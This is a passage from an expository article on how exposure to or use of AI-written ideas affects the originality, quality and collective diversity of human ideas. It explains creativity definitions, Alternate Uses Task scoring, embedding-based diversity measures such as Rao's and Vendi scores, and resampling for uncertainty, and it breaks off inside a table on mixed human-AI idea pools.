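# Do AI-generated ideas make human ideas more different without making them better? Novelty, quality and diversity as separate outcomes

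## What makes an idea new, good, or different from the others

Studies of AI and creativity measure whether seeing or using AI-written ideas makes each of people's own ideas better, and whether it makes their ideas as a whole more varied. *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with more than 800 people, in which participants who saw many AI-written ideas produced more varied ideas but not more original ones. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pools 28 studies and reports nearly the opposite: people working with AI produced work that was more creative, but their ideas were more alike.

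The two results are compatible because "creative" and "varied" mean different things. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the disagreement about AI and culture comes from confusing the creativity of single works with the variety of a whole population of works. The vocabulary makes this confusion easy. Holzner and colleagues note that researchers often use "creativity", "originality" and "novelty" interchangeably. Ashkinaze and colleagues call a score for originality alone "creativity". Doshi and Hauser (2024) studied short stories that people wrote with ideas from OpenAI's GPT-4. Their paper, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, warns of a loss of "collective novelty", meaning that the stories resembled one another.

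### Four outcomes

An idea's *originality* is how unusual or clever raters judge it to be for its task. A program trained on human ratings can stand in for the raters. An idea's *quality* is how good raters judge it to be, which usually means its usefulness or aptness together with its originality. Its *novelty* is how far it lies from ideas that existed before the task. Originality and novelty can differ because a rater can be wrong about what existed before. Someone who has never seen sandals with soles cut from old tires may find the idea highly original, although people in several countries have worn such sandals for generations.

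An *idea pool* is all the ideas that a group of people, or a model, produces for one task. *Collective diversity* is how much the ideas in the pool differ from one another, so it can't be measured for a single idea. *Homogenization* is a fall in collective diversity, and it can happen while every idea in the pool improves.

Psychologists usually define a creative idea as one that is both original and effective. *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests* follows other scholars in tracing this definition to Morris Stein, who in 1953 described creative work as novel and "accepted as tenable or useful or satisfying by a group". A perfect forgery of the Mona Lisa is not creative by this definition because it is not original, however talented the forger. The requirement of effectiveness also excludes ideas that are merely odd, such as wearing a tire as a contact lens.

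Not everyone accepts the second condition. *A meta-analytical review of the impact of mindfulness on creativity* reports the objections that it excludes "brilliant failures" and that everyday creative work may turn out to be useful only later. Researchers who accept both conditions still have trouble combining them into one score, as Kim and Runco point out in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*. If a scorer adds the two parts, the tire contact lens (10 for originality, 0 for effectiveness) ties with a decent idea that scores 5 on each. Kim and Runco propose a weighted geometric mean instead, which multiplies the parts, so a zero on either one makes the whole score zero.

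Many studies score ideas only on novelty and leave out usefulness. Kern, Wu and Chao (2024), in *Assessing novelty, feasibility and value of creative ideas with an unsupervised approach*, object to this practice and split usefulness into feasibility (whether anyone could carry out the idea) and value (how much it would sell for). They asked evaluators to compare two uses of the same object on one of these dimensions while disregarding the others. One check question compared using an umbrella as a fish tank with using it as a weapon. An attentive evaluator should rate the fish tank as more novel, whether or not it would work.

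So "better" needs to be defined each time it appears. When Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that AI made ideas "different, not better", they mean the ideas were no more original. They did not measure usefulness. Doshi and Hauser asked readers about both originality and usefulness. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, measured a product's quality by potential customers' intent to buy it, and had people rate its novelty separately.

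An experiment can also find a gain in quality without finding one in novelty. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026), people wrote metaphors, some of them with suggestions from GPT-4o. The suggestions raised ratings of aptness and explanation for both native and non-native English writers, but raised ratings of novelty and surprise only for the native writers.

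### The Alternate Uses Task

Much of the evidence comes from the Alternate Uses Task, a short test in which people list unusual uses for a common object. The psychologist J. P. Guilford introduced it in the 1960s. In *Assessing the role of attentional inhibition and cognitive flexibility*, participants had two minutes per object, and the experimenter first showed them sample answers for a brick: a doorstop, a paperweight, a step, a diving aid, and something to break a window with.

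Researchers traditionally score the answers for fluency (how many), flexibility (how many different categories), originality and elaboration (how much detail). Flexibility is the closest of these to diversity, but it describes the range of one person's list, and a hundred people could all give the same flexible list. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked each participant for only one use per object, so there were no lists to score for fluency or flexibility.

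One common way of scoring originality measures how rare an idea is among participants' answers, so the score depends on the other answers as well as the idea itself. *The rhythmic mind*, a 2026 study of music and creative confidence, gave a use for a brick two points if fewer than 2% of participants suggested it, one point if 2% to 5% did, and none if it was more common. If one person in a hundred thinks of grinding a brick into pigment, that answer earns two points. If a chatbot leads ten of the hundred to give the same answer, all ten get zero, although the idea is just as clever. Under this rule, a tool that makes answers more alike automatically lowers originality scores. Judges who rate each idea against a fixed standard avoid this problem, so it matters how a study scored originality.

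### Six pools of uses for a tire

Quality and diversity can change independently, as an invented example shows. Suppose four people answer the question "What is a creative use for a tire?", and raters find swings and planters ordinary but like shoe soles, drums and building blocks. Each row of the table is one possible pool of their answers.

| Compared with the starting pool | The four ideas |
|---|---|
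| Starting pool | a swing; a swing for toddlers; a flower planter; a planter for herbs |
| Better and more varied | soles for sandals; the shell of a drum; a building block packed with earth; a mold for round paving stones |
| Better and less varied | soles for sandals; soles for work boots; soles for clogs; grips to strap under shoes on ice |
| No better but more varied | a swing; a flower planter; a bumper for a boat; a doorstop |
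| No better and less varied | a swing; a swing for toddlers; a swing for two; a swing over a pond |

The definitions allow every row. The drum-and-sandal pool would look the same as the pool of soles in a study that reports only average quality, and the same as the pool with the doorstop in one that reports only diversity.

A sixth pool shows how novelty differs from diversity. Suppose nobody has ever proposed cutting a tire's tread so that it plays a tune as it rolls. One person suggests a tread that plucks guitar strings, another one that rings bells, a third one that strikes xylophone bars and a fourth one that taps a drum. All four ideas are far from anything that existed before, but they are nearly the same idea. The pool with the doorstop is the reverse case, because its four uses are very different from one another but people have known all of them for a long time.

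In one experiment, people had to invent a toy from a brick and a fan, some of them with help from ChatGPT. The original researchers found that ChatGPT helped people produce more creative ideas. But when Lennart Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton School reanalyzed the data, they found that the ChatGPT-aided ideas were less varied. Only 6% of them were unique, against 100% of the unaided ideas, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity*. Youngblood and colleagues recount that nine participants, working separately, named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Holzner and colleagues list the model in the original experiments as GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so these percentages are not estimates for current models.

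Variety is easy to increase if quality doesn't matter. Dong and Yakura raised models' sampling temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, and the models' metaphors became more varied. At the highest setting, GPT-4o mini's output became more varied than the other models' could, but about one word in seven was gibberish.

### Turning meaning into distance

A pool of a thousand ideas contains nearly half a million pairs, too many for people to compare, so researchers usually have a computer do it. A program turns each idea into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program learns from large collections of writing to place texts with similar meanings close together. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the method.

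A program might give "a swing" the numbers (3, 4), "a swing for toddlers" (4, 3) and "a bumper for a boat" (4, −3). Each pair of numbers is an arrow of length 5 from the origin. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. For the two swings, it is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96. *Cosine distance* is one minus the cosine, here 0.04. Between the plain swing and the boat bumper, the sum is 12 − 12 = 0, so the distance is 1. Between the toddler swing and the bumper, the distance is 1 − 7/25 = 0.72. A distance of 0 means that the arrows point the same way, and larger values mean that the ideas are less similar.

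The average of the three distances is 0.59, which is one measure of the pool's diversity. Ashkinaze and colleagues instead use the median distance over all pairs. Distance can also be used to estimate novelty if ideas are compared with ideas outside the pool. If the plain swing was already on a list of known uses before the task began, the toddler swing is hardly new, because it is only 0.04 away from the plain swing.

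None of these distances measures how good an idea is. Kern and colleagues note that the distance between an object and its proposed use correlates with human ratings of originality but has no obvious connection to feasibility or value. A pool of ideas can therefore spread out in embedding space because people thought harder or because some of them wrote nonsense.

### Seeing AI ideas and using AI

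The studies also differ in what people do with the AI. *Passive exposure* means seeing AI-written ideas without having asked for them or being told to use them, as when someone scrolls past a list of AI-written gift suggestions and later thinks up a gift. *AI assistance* means using an AI system to do part of the task, such as asking a chatbot to suggest a gift.

Ashkinaze and colleagues distinguished between using a model and seeing its ideas because most earlier experiments had studied use, while far more people probably see AI text than produce it. They suggest that using a model could make people's ideas more alike while seeing its ideas mixed in with human ones makes them more varied, which may also explain the conflicting results. This remains a hypothesis because their experiment had no group that worked with a chatbot, so it could not compare the two directly.

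The effect of AI assistance on diversity can depend on what the AI contributes. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, one group of writers received whole metaphors from the AI, while another group wrote their own metaphors and received only suggestions for explaining them. The first group's metaphors were collectively less diverse than those of writers without AI, but the second group's showed no statistically significant difference in diversity from them.

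### Who needs quality, and who needs variety

A writer, student or grant applicant benefits from the quality of their own idea, but ordinarily not from how much it differs from strangers' ideas. If an AI system improves the idea, using it makes sense, even when everyone else does the same and the ideas converge. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each person's sensible choice leaves the group worse off. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) describes the same conflict in a population that shares one AI agent. Individual quality rises and effort falls, while collective diversity declines as the share of people using the AI grows.

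A firm looking for a new product, by contrast, will build only one or two of the ideas it collects. Terwiesch and colleagues argue that its success depends on the best idea and hardly at all on the average one, since it can throw the bad ones away. Four ideas that each merit 6 out of 10 are worth less to such a firm than four that merit 1, 3, 5 and 9, although the second set has the lower average. This argument favors a wide spread of *quality*, which is different from diversity. Four designs for tire sandals may range from dreadful to brilliant, while four unrelated uses for a tire may all be mediocre. The case for diversity is that a firm does not know in advance which kinds of ideas will be good. If it has collected only designs for tire sandals and customers turn out not to want them, all of its ideas fail.

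In science, the argument for variety is that it gives later work more to build on. Dong and Yakura write that people who picture a problem differently search different parts of it, and that their varied findings can then be combined in new ways. Youngblood and colleagues cite experiments in which groups whose members could all see each other's work quickly settled on the same solution. This helped on easy tasks, but on hard ones, partially connected groups kept enough variation to reach complex innovations that the fully connected groups never produced. Some loss of variety also results from progress, because people give up on poor solutions and refine the ones that work.

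It can be hard to say whether a culture has gained, because its pool of ideas can become more valuable even as the average idea gets worse. Youngblood and colleagues report an economic study of books on Amazon, where new releases roughly tripled as AI-assisted writing spread. Average quality fell, but the number of moderately good books still rose, and the study estimated the gain to readers, beyond what they paid, at about 7%. It is doubtful that the books also became more varied, because plot elements recur far more often across stories written by language models than across stories written by people.

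## How originality, quality and diversity are measured

### Panels of human raters

The most direct way to judge an idea is to have people rate it. In the Alternate Uses Task, at least two trained raters usually score each answer separately, from 1 (not at all creative) to 5 (highly creative). *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely accepted set of instructions, under which raters consider how uncommon the idea is among the answers, how remote it is from what people usually think of, and how clever it is. If two raters disagree badly, they review the answer and agree on a score.

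Researchers check how well raters agree with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the ideas rather than between the raters. An ICC of 1 means perfect agreement, and one near 0 means the scores are mostly noise. In *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models*, Saretzki, Knopf and colleagues (2025) gathered 49,391 answers from eight German studies. The ICCs in those studies ranged from 0.79 to 0.90. They apply to the average of three raters' scores, which is more reliable than one rater's score because individual quirks partly cancel out. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a reliability of 0.79 for three raters corresponds to about 0.55 for one.

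High agreement does not guarantee an informative score. Domanti and colleagues' two raters reached an ICC of 0.93, but 94% of their scores were 2. Raters can also miss a good idea because they don't know enough to recognize it. Saretzki and colleagues give the example of someone who proposes using an object as a guiro. A rater who doesn't know that a guiro is a musical instrument may mark the answer as incomprehensible, so the researchers discarded an answer only if more than half of its raters rejected it.

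Raters also score different things. Those in the German studies looked for both novelty and effectiveness, so their scores measure quality as well as originality. Terwiesch and colleagues had about 20 potential customers judge each product idea by choosing one of five answers, from "definitely would not purchase" to "definitely would purchase". An idea's score was the average of these answers, counted as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

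Manh Hung Nguyen and colleagues, in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, scored each story or hypothesis by multiplying its usability (0 or 1) by its creativity (1 to 3). An unusable piece therefore scores zero, however creative it is. Nearly every piece was rated only once, so agreement between raters could not be checked. This makes the score of any single piece unreliable, although an average over 200 pieces can still be fairly precise.

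### Distance from the prompt

Human raters are expensive and slow, and they get tired, so researchers have tried to replace them with *semantic distance*, the cosine distance between the embedding of an object and the embedding of its proposed use. Domanti and colleagues give the example of a shovel used to "fling tennis balls for a dog to chase". The angle between the two embeddings is 68 degrees, so their cosine similarity is 0.37 and their semantic distance is 1 − 0.37 = 0.63.

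The method is based on a theory that original ideas connect concepts people rarely put together. "Coffee" is 0.46 away from "drink" but 0.93 away from "write", so an idea that joins coffee and writing counts as more original. A computer can score thousands of answers in moments without human raters.

Semantic distance scores match human judgment only loosely. Saretzki and colleagues cite a comparison of 12 languages in which the correlation between semantic distance and human ratings ranged from 0.23 for Hebrew to 0.52 for English. Even in English, then, semantic distance accounts for only about 27% of the variation in human ratings (0.52 squared). One problem is that nonsense can be as far from the object as a brilliant idea is. Another is that a single embedding of a long answer blends the surprising word with the ordinary ones around it. *A mad method to assess idea novelty* proposes using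 the distance from the object to the most remote word in the answer, and finds that this follows human ratings of multi-word answers more closely. OCSAI's *Semantic Scoring* page, which offers semantic distance scoring as a free tool, now recommends scoring by a language model for most purposes.

Semantic distance compares an idea with the object in the question, not with other people's ideas, so it does not measure diversity, although diversity measures also use embeddings.

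### Trained scorers

A trained scorer learns from answers that people have already rated. The best-known example is OCSAI, short for Open Creativity Scoring with Artificial Intelligence, which Organisciak, Acar and colleagues introduced in *Beyond semantic distance* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, which means they continued its training on answers paired with their human ratings until its scores came close to those ratings.

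Ashkinaze and colleagues, who used this scorer in their experiment, describe an early version of its data, with 20,121 answers by 2,025 people about 21 objects, taken from nine studies. Domanti and colleagues give 27,217 answers for the published version. The scorer's correlation with human ratings was 0.81 overall, which accounts for about two-thirds of the variation. Ashkinaze and colleagues used the five objects on which it did best: tires, pants and shoes (0.91 each), tables (0.90) and bottles (0.88).

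GPT-3 is now several generations old, and OCSAI 1.6, which Domanti and colleagues were using in December 2025, runs on the newer GPT-4o-mini. A competing system, CLAUS, was trained on 136,621 answers in 12 languages. Other researchers use a general-purpose model without special training and give it the same instructions as a human rater.

Saretzki and colleagues tested all three approaches on the German answers. The correlation with human ratings was 0.66 for OCSAI, 0.55 for GPT-4 with plain instructions, and 0.46 for CLAUS. The researchers note that correlations of 0.80 or more had come only from tests on held-out answers from the English dataset used for training. Their own test used new studies in another language, and accuracy varied widely. OCSAI's correlation was 0.91 for bricks in one study but 0.43 for car tires in another, although tires had been among the best objects for the original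 scorer. A high correlation in one dataset therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy in another, even for the same object. The GPT-4 scores date from late 2024, so current models may do better.

Human raters don't agree perfectly either, so a correlation of 0.66 is a less serious weakness than it seems. In the five datasets with at least three raters, OCSAI's scores for the original German answers correlated on average at 0.80 with the panel's total, compared with 0.74 for the human raters. Saretzki and colleagues conclude that a model can replace a single rater but not necessarily a whole panel.

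Automatic scores have practical drawbacks too. OCSAI gave 38% of the German answers the same score, 2.3, and so many ties make small differences between groups harder to detect. GPT-4's scores could change over time and with the number of answers submitted at once. Companies also alter their models without notice, so another team may be unable to reproduce a score.

### What automatic scores miss

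A scorer trained to predict originality does not measure usefulness, so researchers need a separate measure of quality.

Length is a more serious problem in comparisons of people and AI. Domanti and colleagues collected 1,265 uses for shoes and forks from 81 Italian students and 3,548 from ChatGPT running GPT-4o. OCSAI's correlation with the human raters was 0.59 on the students' answers but 0.28 on all the answers combined. The human raters scored ChatGPT between the less creative and more creative halves of the students, while OCSAI, CLAUS and GPT-4o all scored it above both.

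The researchers then cut each answer down to its core idea. For example, an AI-written answer might propose a "Portable Zen Garden" and describe filling a shoe with sand and pebbles and adding a toothpick rake. Its core idea is just the name. Without the details, GPT-4o's average score for ChatGPT's answers fell from 3.49 to 2.06. All three scorers now rated the more creative students higher than ChatGPT, although the difference in OCSAI's scores narrowly missed statistical significance.

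OCSAI still scored ChatGPT's core ideas higher than those of the students as a whole, so Domanti and colleagues' conclusion that the preference for AI answers reversed is too strong for OCSAI. It gave ChatGPT's core ideas 2.77 and those of the two halves of the students 2.46 and 2.80, an average of about 2.63. The researchers had also sorted the students into halves by their originality scores, which guarantees that the top half looks good. Length explains part of why OCSAI scored ChatGPT higher, but apparently not all of it.

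Length and polish may influence human raters too, and Domanti and colleagues did not have their raters score the core ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues tested polish by having GPT-4 rewrite 200 student product ideas in its own style, which lengthened them from 63 words to 82 on average. Purchase intent rose by only 0.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.3). The students were MBA students with practice in pitching, so weaker writers might gain more from a rewrite.

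Some AI judges barely distinguish between the texts they score. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human raters found stories by people and by AI about equally original (3.13 and 3.18 out of 5). A language model gave the human stories an average of 4.68 and every AI story a 5, so these scores could not have shown an improvement in the AI stories or a difference between two models that wrote them. *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026) calls the two main errors leniency bias and verbosity bias. Its scoring system weakened the link between an answer's length and its score for detail by about 6% compared with asking a model directly for a score.

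These errors matter most when AI help makes people's answers longer. An automatic scorer could then show a gain in originality that a human panel would not find. Scoring only the core ideas, or having people rate a sample of the answers, would reveal such a false gain.

### Formulas for a pool

Measures of collective diversity start from the distances between ideas. Let *n* be the number of ideas in a pool and d(i, j) the distance between idea i and idea j. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the *mean pairwise distance* is

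mean distance = (sum of d(i, j) over all pairs) ÷ (n(n − 1)/2)

The *median pairwise distance* is the middle value when all the distances are sorted by size. If the number of pairs is even, the median is the average of the two middle values.

Another approach finds the center of the pool. Averaging the embeddings e₁, …, eₙ number by number gives the *centroid* c, and the diversity measure is the average distance from it:

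distance to centroid = (d(e₁, c) + … + d(eₙ, c)) ÷ n

Some researchers compare each idea with the centroid of all the *other* ideas instead. Many studies report centroid distance as a check on the mean pairwise distance, but it can be a weak check. If every embedding has length 1 and both measures use cosine distance, the distance to the centroid is exactly 1 − √(1 − Q), where Q is the mean distance when each idea is also paired with itself. The two measures therefore always rank pools of equal size in the same order.

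The statistician C. R. Rao proposed a more general measure in 1982. Draw an idea from the pool at random, put it back, and draw again. A function called a *kernel*, k(i, j), gives the similarity of the two ideas, with 1 for identical ones. Rao's diversity is the average dissimilarity over all possible draws:

Rao's diversity = (sum of 1 − k(i, j) over all i and j) ÷ n²

The simplest kernel sets k to 1 if two ideas belong to the same category and 0 if they don't. Rao's diversity then becomes the *Gini–Simpson index*, 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …), where p₁, p₂ and so on are the categories' shares of the pool. This is the probability that two random draws from the pool come from different categories. Ecologists use it to measure the chance that two randomly chosen animals from the same forest belong to different species.

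Nguyen and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖²/σ²), where ‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖ is the straight-line distance between two embeddings and σ is the median of such distances in the same type of task. Moving two similar ideas apart therefore raises diversity a lot, but moving two very different ideas farther apart adds almost nothing.

The *Vendi score*, which Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng published in 2023, estimates how many different ideas the pool effectively contains. Put the similarities k(i, j) into a table with n rows and n columns, divide every entry by n, and compute the table's eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ. These are never negative and add up to 1, and each can be read as the share of the pool that lies along one independent direction of meaning. Then

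Vendi score = exp(−(λ₁ ln λ₁ + … + λₙ ln λₙ))

where a zero eigenvalue contributes nothing. A pool of n identical ideas scores 1, and a pool of n completely dissimilar ideas scores n.

The *share of distinct ideas* is easier to explain. It is the number of different ideas divided by the total number of ideas, n, but someone must decide when two ideas are the same. Terwiesch and colleagues also use a *minimum spanning tree*, which links all the ideas into one network with the smallest possible total distance. The average length of its n − 1 links measures how spread out the pool is.

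### Two pools with the same mean

These measures can rank two pools differently on diversity. Suppose that in Pool A, two people suggest making a tire into a swing and two suggest using it as a boat bumper. The distance is 0 between duplicates and 1 between a swing and a bumper. In Pool B, four people suggest four different things, and the distance between any two ideas is 0.667.

Both pools contain six pairs. The distances in Pool A are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the mean is 4/6 = 0.667 and the median is 1. In Pool B all six distances are 0.667, so the mean and median are also 0.667.

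| Measure | Pool A | Pool B | More diverse pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.667 | 0.667 | tie |
| Median pairwise distance | 1 | 0.667 | A |
| Distance to centroid | 0.293 | 0.293 | tie |
| Rao's diversity, with k = 1 − distance | 0.5 | 0.5 | tie |
| Rao's diversity, with a Gaussian kernel | 0.39 | 0.47 | B |
| Gini–Simpson index | 0.5 | 0.75 | B |
| Average link in the spanning tree | 0.333 | 0.667 | B |
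| Vendi score | 2 | 3.46 | B |
| Distinct ideas | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | B |

The centroid, Gaussian and Vendi figures assume embeddings of length 1. The Gaussian figures also use the straight-line distance between ideas in Pool B as σ, but Pool B scores higher than Pool A at any σ, because the kernel adds little extra to the score for the very large distances in Pool A.

Pool B is better for someone who wants a range of options, since it offers four and Pool A only two. The mean is the same for both pools, and the median wrongly ranks Pool A higher, because it is the same whether the two smallest distances are 0 or 0.667.

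In a large pool, the median can also jump from one extreme to the other when a small share of the answers changes. Suppose a hundred people give only two answers, which are completely dissimilar. If fifty people give each answer, 2,500 of the 4,950 pairs join different answers, which is just over half, so the median distance is 1, as high as if all hundred answers were completely dissimilar. If the split is sixty to forty, only 2,400 pairs join different answers, and the median drops to 0, while the mean falls only from 0.51 to 0.48. Real embeddings seldom form such clean groups, so real medians change more smoothly, but a study that relies on the median should also report another measure. Ashkinaze and colleagues used the median as their main measure and also calculated the mean and the distance to the centroid.

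Counting distinct ideas also has a weakness, because the result depends on how far apart two ideas must be to count as different. If a program treats any two ideas less than 0.7 apart as the same, all of Pool B merges into a single idea, while Pool A still has two. A cutoff of 0.5 restores the original count of four against two. The share of distinct ideas in a study therefore means little unless the researchers state the cutoff and show how changing it affects the result.

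### Agreement with human judgments

It is hard to test whether any of these numbers matches what people mean by variety. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) notes that people can judge diversity only in small sets of texts, that their judgments are costly, and that the quality of the writing can influence them. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that an earlier study found a notable gap between automatic measures and human judgment, and that people had trouble judging sets of more than ten sentences.

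Nguyen and colleagues made diversity easier to judge by asking annotators to sort answers into groups instead of giving an overall impression. The answers came from two tasks in which people or models had proposed creative scientific hypotheses, such as why the stars might be vanishing one by one. The researchers sampled ten batches of 20 answers, one for each task in each of five conditions, which ranged from people working alone to answers written entirely by AI. Three annotators, who did not know where the answers came from, independently sorted each batch into groups that expressed the same or a very similar hypothesis. A batch that needed more groups counted as more diverse. The annotators' counts agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.81 between pairs.

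Rao's diversity with the Gaussian kernel followed the average counts closely, with a Pearson correlation (how well the points fit a straight line) of 0.98 and a Spearman correlation (which compares only the rankings of the batches) of 0.92. The Vendi score had the same Spearman correlation, but the share of distinct word pairs reached only 0.39.

The figure of 0.98 probably overstates the agreement. One condition averaged fewer than two groups per batch, while the other four averaged between about 7 and 8.5. Almost any sensible measure would separate that condition from the rest, and a few extreme points can greatly raise a Pearson correlation. The Spearman correlation is a better guide, but it rests on only ten batches. The test supports using these measures to detect a large loss of diversity, but is weaker evidence that they can detect a small change.

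It also covers only the measures and the embedding model that the researchers tried. They did not test the median distance, and they used a recent model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, whereas Ashkinaze and colleagues used an older one, SBERT. Counting groups is a partial measure of diversity, because a batch split into groups of 19 and 1 gets the same count as one split into two groups of 10.

### Varied wording and varied ideas

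The share of distinct word pairs did badly because it measures wording. It divides the number of different two-word sequences in a pool by the total number. Suppose three people answer the tire question with "hang it from a branch", "rope ride for kids" and "something to sway on". No word pair occurs twice, so the pool gets a perfect score of 1, although all three answers describe a swing. Now suppose three other people write "a tire as a swing", "a tire as a drum" and "a tire as a raft". Their pool contains 12 word pairs but only 6 different ones, so it scores 0.5, although its three ideas are different.

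Researchers call these two properties *form diversity* and *content diversity*. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020), Guy Tevet and Jonathan Berant tested measures of content diversity separately by asking people to write sets of responses with either varied or similar content, using varied wording in both cases. A measure of content diversity should distinguish the two kinds of sets, which a measure that only tracks wording should fail to do. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found that content-based measures were more reliable than form-based ones, and that the two types often gave conflicting results.

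Embeddings measure content, but style affects them too. People differ in how they write, and a model tends to write in one style, so a pool of AI ideas can look less diverse than it is. Terwiesch and colleagues checked for this by having a language model rewrite all 400 of their product ideas, human and AI. The gap in diversity between the students and GPT-4 shrank by only 10% to 20%, so most of it came from the ideas themselves.

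The choice of embedding model can also change the result. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) points out that there are millions of embedding models and no obvious way to pick one. A researcher could try several and report the most striking result, even without meaning to mislead. The paper instead uses a set of measures fixed before the analysis, including several general embedding models, one that captures style more than content, and counts of shared words. If a pool of ideas becomes more varied only on the style measure, people have probably changed how they write rather than what they propose.

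### Pool size

Some measures change with the number of ideas, even when the source of the ideas stays the same. If everyone picks one use at random from the same ten possible uses for a tire, a group of ten people will name about 6.5 different uses on average, so about 65% of their ideas are distinct. A group of a hundred will almost certainly name all ten, but only 10% of their ideas are distinct. The larger group looks more varied by the count of distinct ideas and far less varied by the share, although both groups choose their ideas in the same way.

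The links of a spanning tree also tend to get shorter as new ideas fill the gaps between old ones, and a Vendi score cannot exceed the number of ideas. The mean pairwise distance is safer, since adding more ideas of the same kind does not change it on average. Rao's formula depends slightly on the number of ideas because it also pairs each idea with itself. With k = 1 − distance, it equals the mean pairwise distance times (n − 1)/n, which lowers the value by 25% for four ideas and 2% for fifty.

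These effects matter because AI pools are often larger. In Domanti and colleagues' data, ChatGPT gave nearly three times as many answers as the students. The usual solution is to compare samples of equal size. Nguyen and colleagues drew 1,000 samples from each group, each the size of the smallest group, and averaged their diversity.

### How to state the uncertainty

Repeated sampling makes pools comparable, but measuring the uncertainty in a difference between them requires estimating how much the result would change if the experiment were run again with new participants. This estimate is easy to get wrong because a few people can produce a very large number of distances.

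Fifty people who contribute one idea each produce 1,225 pairs of ideas. Each idea appears in 49 pairs, so one unusual idea can raise 49 distances at once. A statistical test that treats the pairs as independent observations will make the result look far more certain than it is. Giving each idea a single value, such as its average distance from the rest of the pool, removes most of this false precision. Some remains because the distance between two ideas counts toward both of their averages, and because several ideas may come from the same person. For example, Terwiesch and colleagues' 200 student ideas came from a class of 50.

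Repeated subsamples from one pool have the same problem. Suppose a researcher draws 50 ideas at random from a pool of 137, calculates their diversity, and repeats this 50 times. Any two draws will share about 18 ideas on average. The spread of the 50 results shows how much measured diversity depends on which of the existing ideas were drawn, not how much it would vary with different participants. If the researcher treats the draws as independent observations, 5,000 draws will make even a trivial difference between two pools look highly significant, without adding any participants. Ashkinaze and colleagues based their test of overall diversity on 50 such draws per pool, so its p-values should be interpreted cautiously.

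The remedy is to resample independent units. If participants worked alone, the unit is the person, and all of a person's answers must stay together. In Nguyen and colleagues' hypothesis study, for example, each participant completed four tasks, so the 200 answers in a condition with participants came from about 50 people.

If participants saw each other's ideas, the unit of analysis is the *response chain*, a sequence of participants in which each sees ideas from earlier ones. When the first person in a chain suggests sandals, the next few may also think of footwear, while people in another chain may think of musical instruments. Twenty ideas from one chain therefore contain much less independent information than twenty ideas from people who never saw one another's work. For ideas from a model, the unit is the session, because earlier ideas in a session can influence later ones.

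One way to resample is the *bootstrap*. With seven chains, a computer draws seven at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some chains can appear more than once and others not at all. It then combines their ideas and calculates the pool's diversity. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate confidence interval. A chain drawn more than once adds exact copies of its ideas, which make the pool look less diverse than it is. When diversity is calculated from distances between ideas, the computer should therefore skip every pair that consists of an idea and its own copy.

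A *permutation test* avoids copies. If each of two conditions has seven chains, a computer can shuffle the condition labels among the 14 whole chains and recalculate the difference in diversity each time. There are 3,432 ways to assign the labels, and if only a few give a difference as large as the observed one, chance is an unlikely explanation. Shuffling the labels of individual ideas would break up the chains and bring back the false precision.

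Some experiments have both kinds of dependence. Ashkinaze and colleagues let a participant contribute to five chains, each for a different object and in a different condition. They analyzed originality scores with a statistical model that had separate terms for the person and the chain. That model can't be applied directly to diversity, which is measured for a whole pool rather than for each idea. A cautious analyst can compute one interval by resampling chains and another by resampling people, then report the wider one.

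## How a set of ideas can spread out while the average idea gets no better

The average quality of a set of ideas depends on how good each idea is, while its diversity depends on how much the ideas differ from one another. If an AI model's ideas are as good on average as people's, mixing them in leaves average quality unchanged. Diversity can still rise or fall, depending on how much the model's ideas differ from people's ideas and from one another.

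### The arithmetic of a mixed pool

Suppose a share x of the ideas in a pool comes from a model and the rest from people. If we draw two ideas at random, the chance that both come from people is (1 − x)², and the chance that both come from the model is x². The chance of getting one of each is 2x(1 − x), because either the first idea or the second can be the model's.

Let D_H be the average distance between two human ideas, D_A the average distance between two of the model's ideas, and D_AH the between-source distance, which is the average distance between a human idea and one of the model's. Weighting each distance by the chance of drawing that kind of pair gives the formula in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*:

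diversity = (1 − x)² D_H + x² D_A + 2x(1 − x) D_AH

Average quality is only a weighted mean of the two sources' averages, Q_H and Q_A:

average quality = (1 − x) Q_H + x Q_A

Suppose D_H = 0.60, D_A = 0.40 and D_AH = 0.70, and raters give both human and AI ideas an average of 3 out of 5. The AI ideas vary less than the human ideas do, but an AI idea and a human idea differ more, on average, than two human ideas.

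| Share from the model | Human pairs | Mixed pairs | Model pairs | Diversity | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.600 | 3 |
| 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0.616 | 3 |
| 25% | 56.25% | 37.5% | 6.25% | 0.625 | 3 |
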